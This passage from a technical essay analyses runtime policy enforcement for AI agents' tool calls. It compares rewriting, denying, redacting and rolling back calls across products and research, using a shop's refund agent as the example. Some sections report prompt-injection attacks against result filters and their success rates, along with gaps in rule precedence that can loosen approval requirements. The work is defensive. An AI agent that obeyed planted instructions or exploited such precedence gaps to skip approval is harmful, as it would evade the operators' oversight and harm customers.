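In Tallam's example, the agent selects a tool whose default permissions are broader than the current step needs. The shop's `lookup_customer` might run with credentials that can read and edit every record. Narrowing lets it run with permission to read only one record, so a lookup of that record returns the same result as before. If the tool tries to do more, the database returns an error to the agent. A rewritten call, by contrast, succeeds at something the agent did not propose. Narrowing is therefore safer when the rule-writer knows what the agent must not access but doesn't know which arguments are right.

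It also requires more of the surrounding system. Every component that checks permissions has to receive the reduced set, and a tool that lacks a permission it needs partway through may leave its work unfinished. It also has to be clear how long the reduction lasts. Tallam's definition applies the smaller set at all later checkpoints, but the example applies it to only one tool call. Under the definition, an agent limited to reading one customer's record could not serve the next customer in the same run.

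### The call that nobody asked for

Suppose the shop caps each of the agent's refunds at €500 instead of sending large ones to the manager. The customer with the coffee machine and the grinder is owed €900. The agent proposes `issue_refund(5120, 900)`, the enforcement point pays €500, and the agent receives a confirmation number and tells her that €900 is on its way. The rewrite meets all three conditions. If the shop also allows only one refund per order, the agent can't refund the other €400 later. If the enforcement point had denied the call, she would have received nothing at first, but the agent would have known that the refund had failed and could have referred her to a person.

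The case illustrates the main objection to rewriting, which runs as follows:

1. The user made a request, and the agent proposed a call to carry it out.
2. The enforcement point runs a different call.
3. Neither the user nor the agent asked for the call that runs.
4. A tool should run only calls that the user or the agent asked for.

It would follow that the shop should deny every non-compliant call and rewrite none.

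Step 3 does not always follow from steps 1 and 2, which only describe a rewrite, because an agent's proposal can differ from the user's request. The customer with the broken kettle asked for her €60 back. If the agent proposes €70 by mistake, the cap restores the amount she wanted. If a planted instruction has added a stranger's address to an email, deleting the address restores what the user intended. Errico treats the software that runs the agent as potentially compromised, which would make a proposal weak evidence of what anybody wants. But the cap produced the right refund for the kettle only because the price happened to match the request, since the enforcement point compared the amount with the price and did not check the customer's message.

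Step 4 leaves out the shop, which owns the money and may decide how the agent spends it. But by forbidding refunds above €500, the shop has ruled out paying €900 without deciding that this customer should get €500 instead.

Someone who is owed €900 would often rather receive €500 than nothing, so rewriting the amount can be better than denying the call. But some actions are useless unless done in full, such as paying a courier who will not collect the parcel for half the fee.

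The objection therefore holds for rules that only set a limit, but is much weaker for rules that determine the right value. The price of the kettle is usually what the customer is owed, so rewriting the amount to that price is reasonable. The €500 limit concerns the agent's authority, not how much the customer is owed, so confirm suits it better.

Accidental changes to calls give some idea of the harm a rewrite can do. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines commands that change between the agent and the tool. With the agents' actions held fixed, 137 of 173 failed test pairs with a changed call passed once a repair program called INTACT had corrected the step responsible. None of the 187 failed pairs with an unchanged call passed. Running a different call can therefore be enough to make a task fail, but these changes were faults in the execution path, so the figures do not measure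 how often a deliberate rewrite does harm.

### What the agent learns about the change

The usual reply to the objection is that the enforcement point can notify the agent that the arguments were changed. Designs differ in what they leave in the agent's history.

| Design | Call in the agent's history | What the agent believes about the €900 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement in the formal model of Aceto and colleagues | the original | €900 went out |
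| Tallam's modify | the changed call | it proposed €500, and €500 went out |
| Reported change | both calls and the reason | it proposed €900, and €500 went out because of the cap |

In the formal model, the program moves to its next state as if α had happened, while the outside world sees β. An agent in that position promises the customer €900 unless the tool's result mentions the actual amount. Tallam's modify instead returns the changed version to the agent "as if it had been the original", and the agent reasons from that version. It then finds a proposal for €500 in its own history, after a conversation about €900. It may conclude that it made a mistake and propose the missing €400, which is under the cap. The shop would then pay the full €900 that its rule was meant to stop, even with no attacker involved. An agent that receives a report of the change could also propose the €400, so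 the shop needs a cap on the total for each order either way. But the report can add that the rest requires a manager.

Tallam's example of a modify makes a stronger case for hiding the change from the agent. The rule replaces a sensitive identifier, such as a card number, with a token, and the agent uses the token in later calls because it appears in its history. If the history kept the original, the agent would keep sending the card number, and the rule would have to replace it each time. This is a good reason to put the changed call in the history, but the agent can still be told about the change. A notice that a token has replaced the card number reveals nothing sensitive and keeps the agent from mistaking the token for an error.

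The notice's wording can matter. Anthropic's reference for Claude Code, its coding agent, advises developers to use factual statements when they add text to the model's context. Text that looks like a system command from outside the conversation can trigger the model's defences against prompt injection, and the model then shows the text to the user instead of treating it as context. "The shop's limit reduced this refund to €500" is therefore better than "You must tell the customer that she will receive €500".

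A report after the call has run may come too late. The agent can explain a reduced refund, but it can't recall an email sent with a paragraph missing. The enforcement point could instead deny the call and suggest r(a), which the agent could then propose. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine that relies on such corrections. It returns denials to the agent so that the agent can correct itself, and does not refer blocked calls to the user. Each correction requires another step by the model, but the agent itself proposes the call that finally runs.

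Reporting may also not help if the agent can't act on the information. In one variant of the INTACT test, the tool's result included the call as sent and as received, but nothing repaired the call. The Qwen2.5 models still passed only 7 and 12 chained tasks in one setup and 0 and 3 in another. Larger models might make better use of the same report.

The operator needs the information whatever the agent receives. Errico requires the record of each decision to include modifications, with the matching policy and the reason. The session context in AARM grows by one entry per action:

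Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∪ {aₙ, oₙ, δₙ}

Here aₙ is the action, oₙ its output, and δₙ a set of derived signals, such as how far the agent has drifted from the original request. The formula has one term for the action, so after a rewrite the implementer has to choose between the proposed call and the executed one. A cap on total refunds needs the executed call, because it must count the €500 that the shop paid. But if an agent has tried five times to copy a stranger into an email, and a rule has deleted the address each time, the executed calls don't show the attempts. The implementer can avoid the choice by storing both calls.

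### Changed arguments in Claude Code

Claude Code lets developers attach hooks, which are programs that run at fixed points in the agent's work. According to Anthropic's reference, a `PreToolUse` hook receives the tool's name and arguments before the call runs and can return allow, deny, ask or defer. It can also return `updatedInput`, a changed set of arguments. A rewrite therefore accompanies a decision rather than being a fifth one, much like an obligation in XACML.

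An example in the hooks guide for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, redirects the agent's file writes to an isolated directory. The hook puts `/sandbox` in front of each path and returns allow, so the changed call runs without user confirmation.

The example rewrite has three flaws. It turns `/home/report.txt` into `/sandbox/home/report.txt`, but a second pass produces `/sandbox/sandbox/home/report.txt`, which breaks condition 3. It changes only calls that write, so an agent that reads `/home/report.txt` afterwards will find an old version or no file. It returns no message about the new location, although the guide describes a `systemMessage` field for text visible to the model. A production version should skip paths already in the sandbox, redirect reads as well, and report the change.

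The guide requires `updatedInput` to come with allow, but the reference also describes hooks that return it without a decision. The difference matters because allow approves the entire call. The sandbox hook checks only where the file goes, but by returning allow it also approves the contents.

The reference shows a further problem in auto mode, in which a server reviews the agent's calls. The review covers the arguments that the model wrote, so a hook that changes them afterwards could cause an unreviewed call to run. Claude Code handles a change that arrives without a decision as follows:

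1. It can deny the changed call, because the server reviewed a different one.
2. In some sessions, the denial includes an explanation, and the model can then propose the changed call itself, which the server reviews.
3. If the model repeats the changed arguments exactly in its next response, the hook runs again and can still deny the call or send it to the user.
4. Claude Code ignores any further change from the hook, so the call that runs is the one the server reviewed.

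In effect, the agent has to adopt the rewrite. Step 4 also stops a hook like the one in the sandbox example from adding its prefix a second time. However, in the sessions that show the explanation, hooks from a settings file or a plugin can change shell commands and file edits without this denial, except in certain cases.

Hooks also use `updatedInput` to fill in information that the model could not have supplied. When the agent calls the tool for asking the user a question, a hook can collect the answer through the developer's own interface and return it in the arguments, along with an allow decision. The objection about unrequested calls is weak here because the added text is the user's own answer. For tools from external servers that declare that they need user interaction, Claude Code still shows its approval prompt, because it can't confirm that the hook consulted anybody.

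### Rewriting compared with refusing

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 compares rewritten calls with refusals on the same agents. Sankar and colleagues come closest, but they tested only refusals on live agents. They ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. In one condition, a denial stated only that the call had not run. In the other, it named the violated rule and added a hint.

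| | Bare denial | Denial with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions that the agent later carried out properly | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |
| Tasks solved | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The difference in tasks solved could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Even when given the reason, agents recovered fewer than one in ten denied actions. Many of the other actions should never run, but the low figure suggests that automatic corrections could help some tasks.

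To see how many denials rewriting could have avoided, Sankar and colleagues replayed 1,613 of them after the runs had ended. Argument values caused only 252. The others needed an earlier step, the customer's approval, a different tool or no call at all, so changing the arguments could not have fixed them. The search found a provably compliant replacement for 88 of the 252, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Rewriting could have replaced about 5% of all the denials in this setting. The share would be higher for a shop whose rules mostly limit amounts.

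In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later proposed the same replacement on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded. Of the other 66 tasks, 7 succeeded. The search therefore seems to find corrections that work, although an agent that finds the right correction may also be better at the rest of the task. None of the agents received a replacement from the search, so the 66 cases do not show how many more tasks would have succeeded with a rewrite.

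## Redacting results and undoing effects after the call

Once a tool has run, a rule can change only what the agent learns. That is enough for a read such as `lookup_customer` if the shop's concern is that the agent will see a full card number and pass it on, because the rule can mask the number in the result. Redacting the result of a write such as `issue_refund` doesn't reverse the payment, and an agent that receives no confirmation number may propose the refund again.

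Logs can hide this difference. Singh and Srinivasa (2026) warn in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* that a decision log can record a block even when a record of effects shows that the data arrived. In testing coding agents, they therefore judged each run by saved files and server receipts. The shop should likewise log a refund with a withheld result as paid, not blocked.

### Monitors that handle results

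In Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's model, automata read and output actions, but the actions have no results. Ligatti and Reddy point out that this model can't represent even a program that reads an input and prints it, because what it prints depends on the result of reading. Their alternative, the mandatory results automaton, sits between the program and the system and handles both the actions going to the system and the results coming back. The program waits for a result after every action, much as an agent waits for a tool.

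Such a monitor has a set of events E, a set of states Q, a starting state q₀ and a transition function:

δ: Q × E → Q × E

δ takes the current state and an incoming event, and returns the next state and the event the monitor sends out. Either event can be an action or a result, which is enough to express most of the seven outcomes. In the table, "in" marks an event the monitor receives and "out" marks one it sends.

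| Outcome | Sequence of events |
|---|---|
| Allow | refund in, refund out, receipt in, receipt out |
| Deny | refund in, refusal out |
| Rewrite | refund of €70 in, refund of €60 out, receipt in, receipt out |
| Confirm | refund in, question to the manager out, "yes" in, refund out, receipt in, receipt out |
| Redact | lookup in, lookup out, record in, masked record out |

A rule against double refunds has to act before "refund out", while a rule about card numbers can wait until "record in".

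Ligatti and Reddy's example of a result filter removes hidden files from a directory listing. The shop's filter for customer records would have the same form, with a state T for "lookup in progress" and a state F for everything else:

δ(F, e) = (T, e) if e is a lookup

δ(F, e) = (F, e) if e is anything else

δ(T, e) = (F, mask(e))

A policy in this model can also cover the events that the monitor receives. For example, the shop can require that a masked record follows every record that comes in. A run that stops just after a record comes in violates this policy, but adding the masked record repairs the run, so the policy is not a safety property in Schneider's sense. The monitor can still enforce it because the monitor itself produces the masked record. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) shows that monitors of this kind can enforce every safety policy and some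 policies that require something to happen eventually.

### When a masked answer is false

The automaton determines when to apply the mask but not what makes a mask good. *On the Correctness Criteria of Fine-Grained Access Control in Relational Databases* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2007) gives three criteria for answering a query when a policy hides some cells of a table. Let S(D, Q) be the full answer to query Q on database D, and A(D, P, Q) the answer under policy P. D ≡ D′ means the two databases agree on everything P allows the reader to see. X ⊑ Y means every row of X matches a row of Y, apart from cells that X marks as unauthorised.

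- *Secure*: if D ≡ D′, then A(D, P, Q) = A(D′, P, Q). Changing a hidden value never changes the answer.
- *Sound*: A(D, P, Q) ⊑ S(D, Q). The answer may leave things out, but it contains nothing false.
- *Maximum*: if R ⊑ S(D′, Q) for every D′ ≡ D, then R ⊑ A(D, P, Q). The answer includes everything that would be true whatever the hidden values were.

"Sound" means something different here than in runtime enforcement, where it means that the output complies with the policy. That property is closer to what Wang and colleagues call "secure".

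Their main example shows how an answer can be secure but false. A table lists five customers (the original also includes phone numbers), and the policy hides Nick's age. The query asks for all customers except those aged 25 or over. An earlier system by LeFevre and colleagues replaces hidden cells with an empty value, NULL, and treats any comparison with NULL as failed.

| Customer | Real age | Age after masking | In the correct answer | In the answer from the masked table |
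|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda | 32 | 32 | no | no |
| Mary (C002) | 29 | 29 | no | no |
| Nick | 34 | NULL | no | **yes** |
| Jack | 21 | 21 | yes | yes |
| Mary (C005) | 30 | 30 | no | no |

The comparison "25 or over" fails for Nick, who is 34, so the query does not exclude him. The answer does not reveal his age, but it leads the reader to believe he is under 25.

Wang and colleagues fix this by evaluating the two halves of the query differently. The first half keeps only rows that definitely match, while the half after "except" removes every row that might match. Nick might be 25 or over, so the query removes him and returns only Jack. A separate query for customers aged 25 or over also leaves Nick out, so comparing the two answers reveals only that his age is hidden.

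An agent can make the same mistake without any database query. Suppose the shop deletes the refund history from the records that `lookup_customer` returns, then asks the agent to email a voucher to every customer who has never had a refund. Every record looks as if the customer never had one, so the agent emails everybody a voucher. Replacing the history with "hidden by shop policy; refunds may exist" would give the agent a reason to stop and ask. But a language model has no built-in rule for treating hidden values as possible exclusions, so the shop can't rely on it to do so.

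The shop could instead have a tool compute the list and return only the names. That list would be correct, but it would fail the secure criterion because it depends on the hidden values. The shop would first have to decide that the agent may know who has had a refund, even if it may not see the details.

Wang and colleagues prove that an algorithm that is secure for one query stays secure when users issue many queries or pool their answers. The proof covers only reading, and they leave open what happens when a user changes the database between queries. Agents both read and change data. An agent that isn't allowed to see how much the shop has refunded on an order could propose refunds of different sizes and infer the total from which ones are refused for exceeding the cap.

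### Keeping secrets from the model

One purpose of redaction is to keep secrets from the model, since an agent can't leak a card number it never received. Redaction can also keep secrets from the company that hosts the model, because the agent sends that company a transcript that includes tool results. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) gives the example of a debugging command that lists running programs and also prints an access key. The key then stays in the transcript for later turns.

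The agent may still need the secret to do its work. SlotGuard, a program that runs on the user's side, deals with this in four steps:

1. It searches prompts and tool results for sensitive values.
2. It replaces paths, email addresses and similar identifiers with numbered labels that keep the original's shape. For example, `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. Passwords and keys become invented values in the same format.
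3. It uses the same stand-in for the same value throughout the session.
4. When the model proposes a call that contains a stand-in, the program checks it and restores the original just before the call runs.

This kind of redaction therefore needs a matching rewrite on the way out. Wang and colleagues similarly mask hidden keys with named variables that a query can compare. The query can still tell that two orders came from the same hidden customer, which it could not do if both customer numbers became NULL.

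Xia and Park compared ways of redacting on 200 constructed workflow tasks. The typed placeholders in the table follow an existing tool, VibeGuard.

| What the model receives | DeepSeek-V3.2 | gpt-5.4 | Kimi-K2.6 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| SlotGuard's stand-ins | 89.5% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| Typed placeholders | 38.5% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
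| Generic labels | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The tasks depend heavily on file paths and credentials, so generic labels would probably do less damage in a customer's record than they do in these tests. One explanation Xia and Park offer for the failures is that a label such as `API_KEY` can lead the model to infer that the credential is missing. Nick's case involves the same mistake of treating a hidden value as absent.

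Invented values avoid that error, but they are unsound by the database criteria because nothing marks them as unauthorised. If the shop's agent received an invented card number, it might tell the customer that her refund went to a card ending in 4821 when no such card exists. To prevent this, the enforcement point would have to restore the real digits in outgoing emails as well as in tool calls. Showing the agent the real last four digits is simpler for the shop and keeps the email accurate.

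Redaction works only if the system finds the secret. That is easy when a card number has its own field in the record, but harder when a customer has typed it into a message. *RedactionBench* (2026) tests redaction of personal data on 200 documents, and the best systems, frontier models with tools, average only 0.71 on its R-Score. Secrets can also arrive in pieces. In Xia and Park's tests, 23.5% of 852 planted credentials still leaked when the system replaced only the values it recognised directly, because parts of them remained elsewhere in the transcript. Tracking related fragments across the session eliminated the leaks on the same set.

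### Removing planted instructions

Redaction is also meant to protect the agent from instructions planted in a tool's result. *LivePI* (2026) notes that a check on tool calls acts only after the model has read and reasoned over such text, so it adds a filter that runs before the model reads anything.

If the agent needs only a few values, a program can extract those and drop the rest. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) explains that this fails when the agent has to summarise an entire email. Its remedy is to show the email to a language model and check whether the model proposes a tool call. If it does, the system either rejects the email or asks the model to remove the passage responsible. This suits summaries, but in the shop the filter would treat a customer's request such as "Please refund order 4417" as an attack, because the request should lead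 to a tool call.

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) describe a filter called the Sanitizer, a language model that receives the user's task as well as the tool's result and reproduces the result without any suspected instructions. They tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent.

| Defence | Tasks solved without attacks | Tasks solved under attack | Successful attacks |
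|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Classifier that detects injections | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Sanitizer and a filter on arguments | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0.0% |

The Sanitizer lowers task completion by about 9 points when there is no attack and raises it by about 19 points under attack. Judged by completed tasks alone, it would break even only if roughly a third of all tasks contained an attack, so the case for using it depends on the attacks it stops. Its effect without attacks also varies. On τ-bench, a benchmark of conversational tasks, the share of tasks solved without attacks rose from 51.7% to 59.1%.

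Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine AgentDojo tasks on which the agent did worse with the Sanitizer in at least two of three runs. In seven, the agent made a mistake despite having the information it needed, and in the other two, the Sanitizer had removed necessary information. They do not report whether the Sanitizer ever changed a number while writing out a result, which would matter to a shop that pays refunds based on those numbers. The shop could avoid the risk by leaving prices and order numbers untouched and filtering only free text.

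Other measurements confirm that stopping attacks can reduce the number of legitimate tasks an agent completes. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recomputes results from AgentDojo's published logs for 76 tasks. An injection classifier lowered successful attacks to 7.9%, but tasks solved without attacks fell from 67.1% to 42.1%. A defence that filters no results, and instead has a model choose the relevant tools before the run starts, allowed 6.5% of attacks and left 69.7% of tasks solved. In *CT0* (2026), one guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 of 64, but harmless tasks completed fell from 23 to 13 of 32. This loss is not inevitable, since only 2 attacks succeeded with another guard and 22 harmless tasks were still completed.

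The zero in the Sanitizer's row holds only for attacks already known. Bhagwatkar and colleagues then tested stronger attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Disguising the instruction as trustworthy metadata worked in 12.5% of cases. A language model that was told about the defence and revised each failed attack up to ten times raised the total to 30.0%. The same attacks succeeded in 75.5% of cases against PromptArmor, a competing filter. The Sanitizer is therefore the stronger of the two, but a shop can't treat its output as safe.

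A rule on the next call can catch some of what a filter misses. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) describes a check on the target of each call, such as an address or an account. If the target appears in a tool's output but not in the user's task, the check requires that it came from a typed field of a read-only tool or that a fixed rule covers it. So the shop's agent could write to the address in the email field of a customer's record, but not to one that appears only in the text of a message. Mean attack success stayed below 1% against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The check governs only where an action goes, so it would not catch a card number in an email to a permitted address.

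### Rolling back a committed effect

None of the seven outcomes reverses something that has already happened. Among published designs for agents, Tallam's defines an outcome that tries to. Tallam's *rollback* takes the current state σ, an earlier checkpoint σ₀ and a list C of the operations with side effects since then. For C = o₁, …, oₙ, undoing the latest first, the system runs

oₙ⁻¹, …, o₁⁻¹

and then restores the agent to σ₀. The idea comes from sagas, a technique for long database transactions that splits the work into steps and pairs each step with a compensating one.

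Suppose the agent mixes up two order numbers and refunds order 4471, which belongs to another customer. A rule on the result compares the name on the confirmation with that of the customer in the conversation and triggers a rollback because they differ. How much the shop can recover depends on what the agent has done by then.

| Effect | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the fraud ledger | a reversing entry | two entries that cancel out |
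| Store credit | cancel the credit | nothing, unless the customer has spent it |
| `issue_refund` | charge the card again | two transactions on her statement, or a debt if the charge fails |
| `send_email` | a second email with a correction | the first email, which she may have acted on |
| Customer record shown to the agent | restore the agent to the checkpoint | any copy that the model's host has kept |

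Even a read can leave something that nobody can undo, which is why redaction has to happen before the agent receives the record.

Tallam has the policy classify each action in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the non-compensable ones. Even a shop that never rolls anything back can use this classification to identify the calls that most need a confirm rule. Tallam also treats permission for an action as permission for its compensation if the condition behind the action later proves false. That is reasonable for a ledger entry, but a customer who accepted a refund has not agreed to a new charge on her card, and the shop can't agree for her through its policy.

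The system has to checkpoint the agent's state just before each call that has an effect. The overhead grows with the length of the agent's context, so Tallam recommends saving only the changes since the last checkpoint. Restoring a checkpoint also removes the failed attempt from the agent's history. Under a literal reading of the definition, the agent returns to the moment before it refunded order 4471, with nothing to stop it from making the same mistake. To prevent this, the system should add a note about what went wrong or a temporary rule that denies the same call.

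Other agents may act on an effect before it is undone. If one agent issues €60 of store credit and the customer spends €20 of it on an order through another agent, cancelling the credit would leave that order partly unpaid. Tallam adopts optimistic concurrency control, in which agents work without waiting for each other and the system checks for conflicts afterwards, but does not specify how to resolve a conflict like this one. Tallam also concedes that rollback is the part of the design furthest from what current agent software can do. The reference implementation tests the core of the policy engine, not a live agent, so it provides no figures on how often a rollback succeeds.

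A shop can rely less on rollback by running irreversible actions last. The email about the refund already has to wait for the confirmation number, so a rule can also hold it until the checks on the refund's result have passed. If those checks show that the refund went to the wrong order, the shop has to recover the payment, but it hasn't sent the email yet.

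## Combining rules that call for different outcomes

Suppose the shop's agent proposes a €150 refund. One rule allows it because the order is recent, and another requires a manager's approval because the amount is above €100. If the possible outcomes are allow, confirm and deny, the combining algorithm can take the strictest one. This doesn't work when two rules rewrite the same argument or name different approvers.

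### Taking the strictest outcome

The three outcomes have a natural order of strictness:

allow < confirm < deny

If F is the set of outcomes from the rules that fired, the decision is

D(F) = max F

For the €150 refund, F = {allow, confirm}, so the decision is confirm. If the shop has already refunded the order in full, F also contains deny, and the decision is deny.

The order of the rules doesn't matter, because a set has the same maximum however its members are listed. Also, when a further rule fires, the decision either stays the same or becomes stricter:

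F ⊆ G ⇒ D(F) ≤ D(G)

This property, monotonicity, lets people work on the rules independently. The shop's fraud team can add a deny rule without reading the refund team's rules, and no allow rule added later can cancel it.

Monotonicity can fail only for calls that no existing rule covers. For such a call, F is empty and has no maximum, so the language needs a default. If the default is deny, the first allow rule to cover the call loosens the decision from deny to allow. If the default is allow, adding a rule never loosens a decision.

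Taking the strictest outcome also works for calls with several parts. Claude Code splits a compound shell command into its subcommands. According to Anthropic, a deny or ask rule applies if it matches any subcommand, but the whole command runs without a prompt only if every subcommand is allowed. The shop could treat an email with several recipients the same way, so that one forbidden address blocks the email.

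The drawback is that nobody can add an exception as a separate rule. In Claude Code, an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule, and a narrow allow rule does not override a broad ask rule. If the shop wants to stop requiring approval for refunds to business customers, it has to change the condition of the confirm rule. That is easy in a short file but harder when the confirm rule belongs to another department.

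In a ranking of outcomes, halt fits above deny, but defer has no obvious place. If a refund needs both a manager's approval and the warehouse's scan of the returned parcel, a ranking returns only one of confirm and defer. Faramesh solves this by evaluating the call again after each wait. Once the manager has approved, the confirm rule no longer fires, so the next evaluation returns defer. AARM doesn't require a second evaluation after a person's approval, so a system built to that specification could pay the refund before the parcel arrives.

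A decision point that takes the strictest outcome can stop at the first deny, but this can skip other work, much as XACML loses obligations under deny-overrides. In Mistral AI's command-line agent, the first deny skips the remaining hooks for that call, so a hook that logs attempted refunds would not log one that an earlier hook denied.

### One pair of rules in different products

Not every product ranks the outcomes by strictness. Suppose one rule allows `issue_refund`, another requires a person's approval for it, and both match the €150 refund. Claude Code, the coding tool Qoder, and the agent framework AgentScope all require approval. RunAgents, a platform that checks agents' outgoing calls, does too, according to the ranking in its *Policy Model*.

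Azure SRE Agent, which maintains cloud systems, ranks allow above ask, according to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*. Docker's *Permissions* describes the same ranking for ordinary permission rules in Docker Agent, a program for running agents. Docker Agent ranks ask above allow for mandatory checks called `tool_guard` hooks, according to Docker's *Hooks*.

| Product | Order of precedence | The €150 refund |
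|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | deny, ask, allow | waits for approval |
| Qoder | deny, built-in safety checks, ask, allow | waits for approval |
| AgentScope | deny, ask, allow | waits for approval; denied in a mode where no user can answer |
| RunAgents | deny, approval required, allow | blocked until approval |
| Azure SRE Agent (Microsoft) | deny, allow, ask | runs |
| Docker Agent, permission rules (Docker) | deny, allow, ask | runs |
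| Docker Agent, `tool_guard` hooks (Docker) | deny, ask, allow | waits for approval |

Under either ranking, the order in which people write the rules has no effect, because the decision is always the highest-ranked outcome among the rules that apply. But the Azure agent's ranking, ask < allow < deny, does not go from least to most strict. Because allow outranks ask, adding an allow rule can remove an approval requirement.

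Microsoft explains that this lets a user who has already checked a tool skip further prompts in one conversation. Only an administrator can write an ask rule, but any user can add such an allow rule, so users can switch off the administrator's default. In the agent's Autonomous mode, when a rule returns ask, the system approves the call automatically instead of prompting a person. An administrator who wants a person to decide every time needs a hook that returns ask, because a hook's answer takes precedence over the rules and the mode.

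A hook can also loosen the rules. In the Azure agent, a hook created by an administrator can return allow and override even a global deny, although the system logs each override. In Claude Code, a hook's allow does not bypass deny rules, according to Anthropic. A fraud team's deny rule would therefore be final in Claude Code, but a hook could override it in the Azure agent. According to ragnoroct's feature request, *Support authoritative `allow`, `deny`, and `ask` verdicts from hooks*, only a hook's deny had a meaningful effect in the code editor Cursor, so a hook could forbid a command but not require approval for it.

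Docker's two rankings create one kind of approval that users can waive and another that they can't. If an agent's author writes an ask rule for pushing code, a user's global allow rule cancels it. Docker tells authors who need confirmation to narrow or remove the allow rule. A `tool_guard` hook that returns ask requires approval regardless of the allow rules. Having both kinds is reasonable, but calling both "ask" makes mistakes more likely.

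Even when the strictest outcome takes precedence, checks can run in an unhelpful order. RunAgents lets developers list the operations that each tool may perform, but checks this list only after the policy has allowed the call or a person has approved it. A manager could approve a refund that the list then blocks. This is safe but wastes the manager's time, so checks that can only deny should run before anyone is asked for approval.

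### Numbers and positions

Other languages let the author rank individual rules. In Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification, each rule has a numeric priority, and the matching rule with the highest number decides. Its rules can allow, deny or log a call but cannot send it to a person, so the example pair has to become an allow rule and a deny rule. If the deny rule has priority 10 and the allow rule priority 20, the refund runs. Ranking rules this way makes exceptions easy to write, but a new rule can loosen any decision. Priorities default to 0, and the evaluation procedure doesn't specify which of two rules with equal priority comes first. AARM instead defers the call when rules of equal priority conflict.

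The draft tries to protect important denials when a company has policy files at several levels. A file lower in the hierarchy cannot replace a deny rule from a file above it. Read literally, this protection has two gaps:

- The lower file can add an allow rule with a new name and a higher priority. The merged list puts that rule first, so it decides.
- The lower file can set `inherit` to false, which excludes every file above it.

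Microsoft also defines a deny-overrides strategy, which would close the first gap if the engine applied it to the merged rules, but the default strategy follows the priorities.

If rules have no priority numbers, their order in the file can determine which one is used. XACML's first-applicable algorithm uses the first rule that applies, while Git's ignore files use the last pattern that matches. In the example pair, the order determines whether the refund runs or waits for approval. An author can write a general rule and put exceptions before it if the first match is used, or after it if the last is, but sorting the file alphabetically may change which refunds need approval.

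### Three rules and a €900 refund

Rewrites cause problems that no ranking of outcomes can solve. Suppose the agent proposes a €900 refund for the coffee machine and the grinder, and the shop has three rules:

- *A* caps a refund at €500.
- *B* adds €20 for return shipping.
- *C* requires a person's approval above €600.

All three rules apply to the proposed call. If confirm ranks above rewrite, the manager approves €900 and the shop pays it, without the cap or the shipping. If rewrite ranks above confirm, nobody has to approve the refund, and the ranking doesn't determine whether to use A or B.

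The shop could instead run the rules one after another, with each receiving the amount the previous one left. Then no rule is ignored, but the order matters.

| Order | Steps | Refund | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 900 → 500 → 520; C does not fire | €520 | none |
| A, C, B | 900 → 500; C does not fire; 500 → 520 | €520 | none |
| B, A, C | 900 → 920 → 500; C does not fire | €500 | none |
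| B, C, A | 900 → 920; C fires; 920 → 500 | €500 | for €920 |
| C, A, B | C fires; 900 → 500 → 520 | €520 | for €900 |
| C, B, A | C fires; 900 → 920 → 500 | €500 | for €900 |

If A runs before B, the refund exceeds the cap, but in the reverse order the cap removes the shipping. If C runs before the cap, the manager approves an amount that the shop doesn't pay, and if it runs after, nobody reviews a request for €900.

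The order matters because the rules don't specify whether the cap includes shipping, or whether C applies to the amount the agent requested or the amount the shop pays. If C is meant to protect the shop's money, a €500 refund needs no approval. If C is meant to catch agents that make unusual requests, it should test the original €900. A rule language can let the rule's author choose by offering both values in conditions, for example as `proposed.amount` and `final.amount`.

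### How products combine two rewrites

Products also differ in which version of the call each rewriting hook receives and which rewrite takes effect. In Docker Agent, rewriting hooks run in sequence, and each receives the call as the previous hook left it. In OpenClaw, an agent program that developers extend with plugins, each handler function that a plugin registers receives a copy of the original call, and the last rewrite takes effect, according to OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks*. The coding agent Crush runs hooks in parallel and also uses the last rewrite. Claude Code doesn't merge rewrites or guarantee which one it uses, and Anthropic advises against having more than one hook rewrite the same tool's input.

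The table applies A and B to the €900 refund, assuming that hooks in Crush and Claude Code start from the original amount.

| Product | A listed before B | B listed before A |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Agent (Docker) | €520 | €500 |
| OpenClaw | €920 | €500 |
| Crush | €920 | €500 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | €500 or €920 | €500 or €920 |

The €920 refunds are the worst result because, when only the last rewrite is kept, a harmless rule about shipping removes the cap entirely. Running the rules in sequence can exceed the cap by at most €20.

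Sequential rewriting also works better when hooks change different arguments. A Docker hook returns only the arguments it changes, and the others stay as they were, so one hook can limit the refund while another replaces a card number in the same call.

In OpenClaw, C applies wherever it appears in the list, because its handler always receives the original €900. The first approval request freezes the arguments selected so far. If C runs first, it freezes €900, so A and B can no longer change the amount and the manager approves €900. If the order is A, C, B, the manager approves €500, and B cannot add the shipping. The freeze ensures that the approved call is the one that runs, but a shop using OpenClaw should put its cap before any rule that requires approval. Later handlers can still block the call, so a final rule that denies refunds above €500 would also enforce the limit.

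### Two approvers for one call

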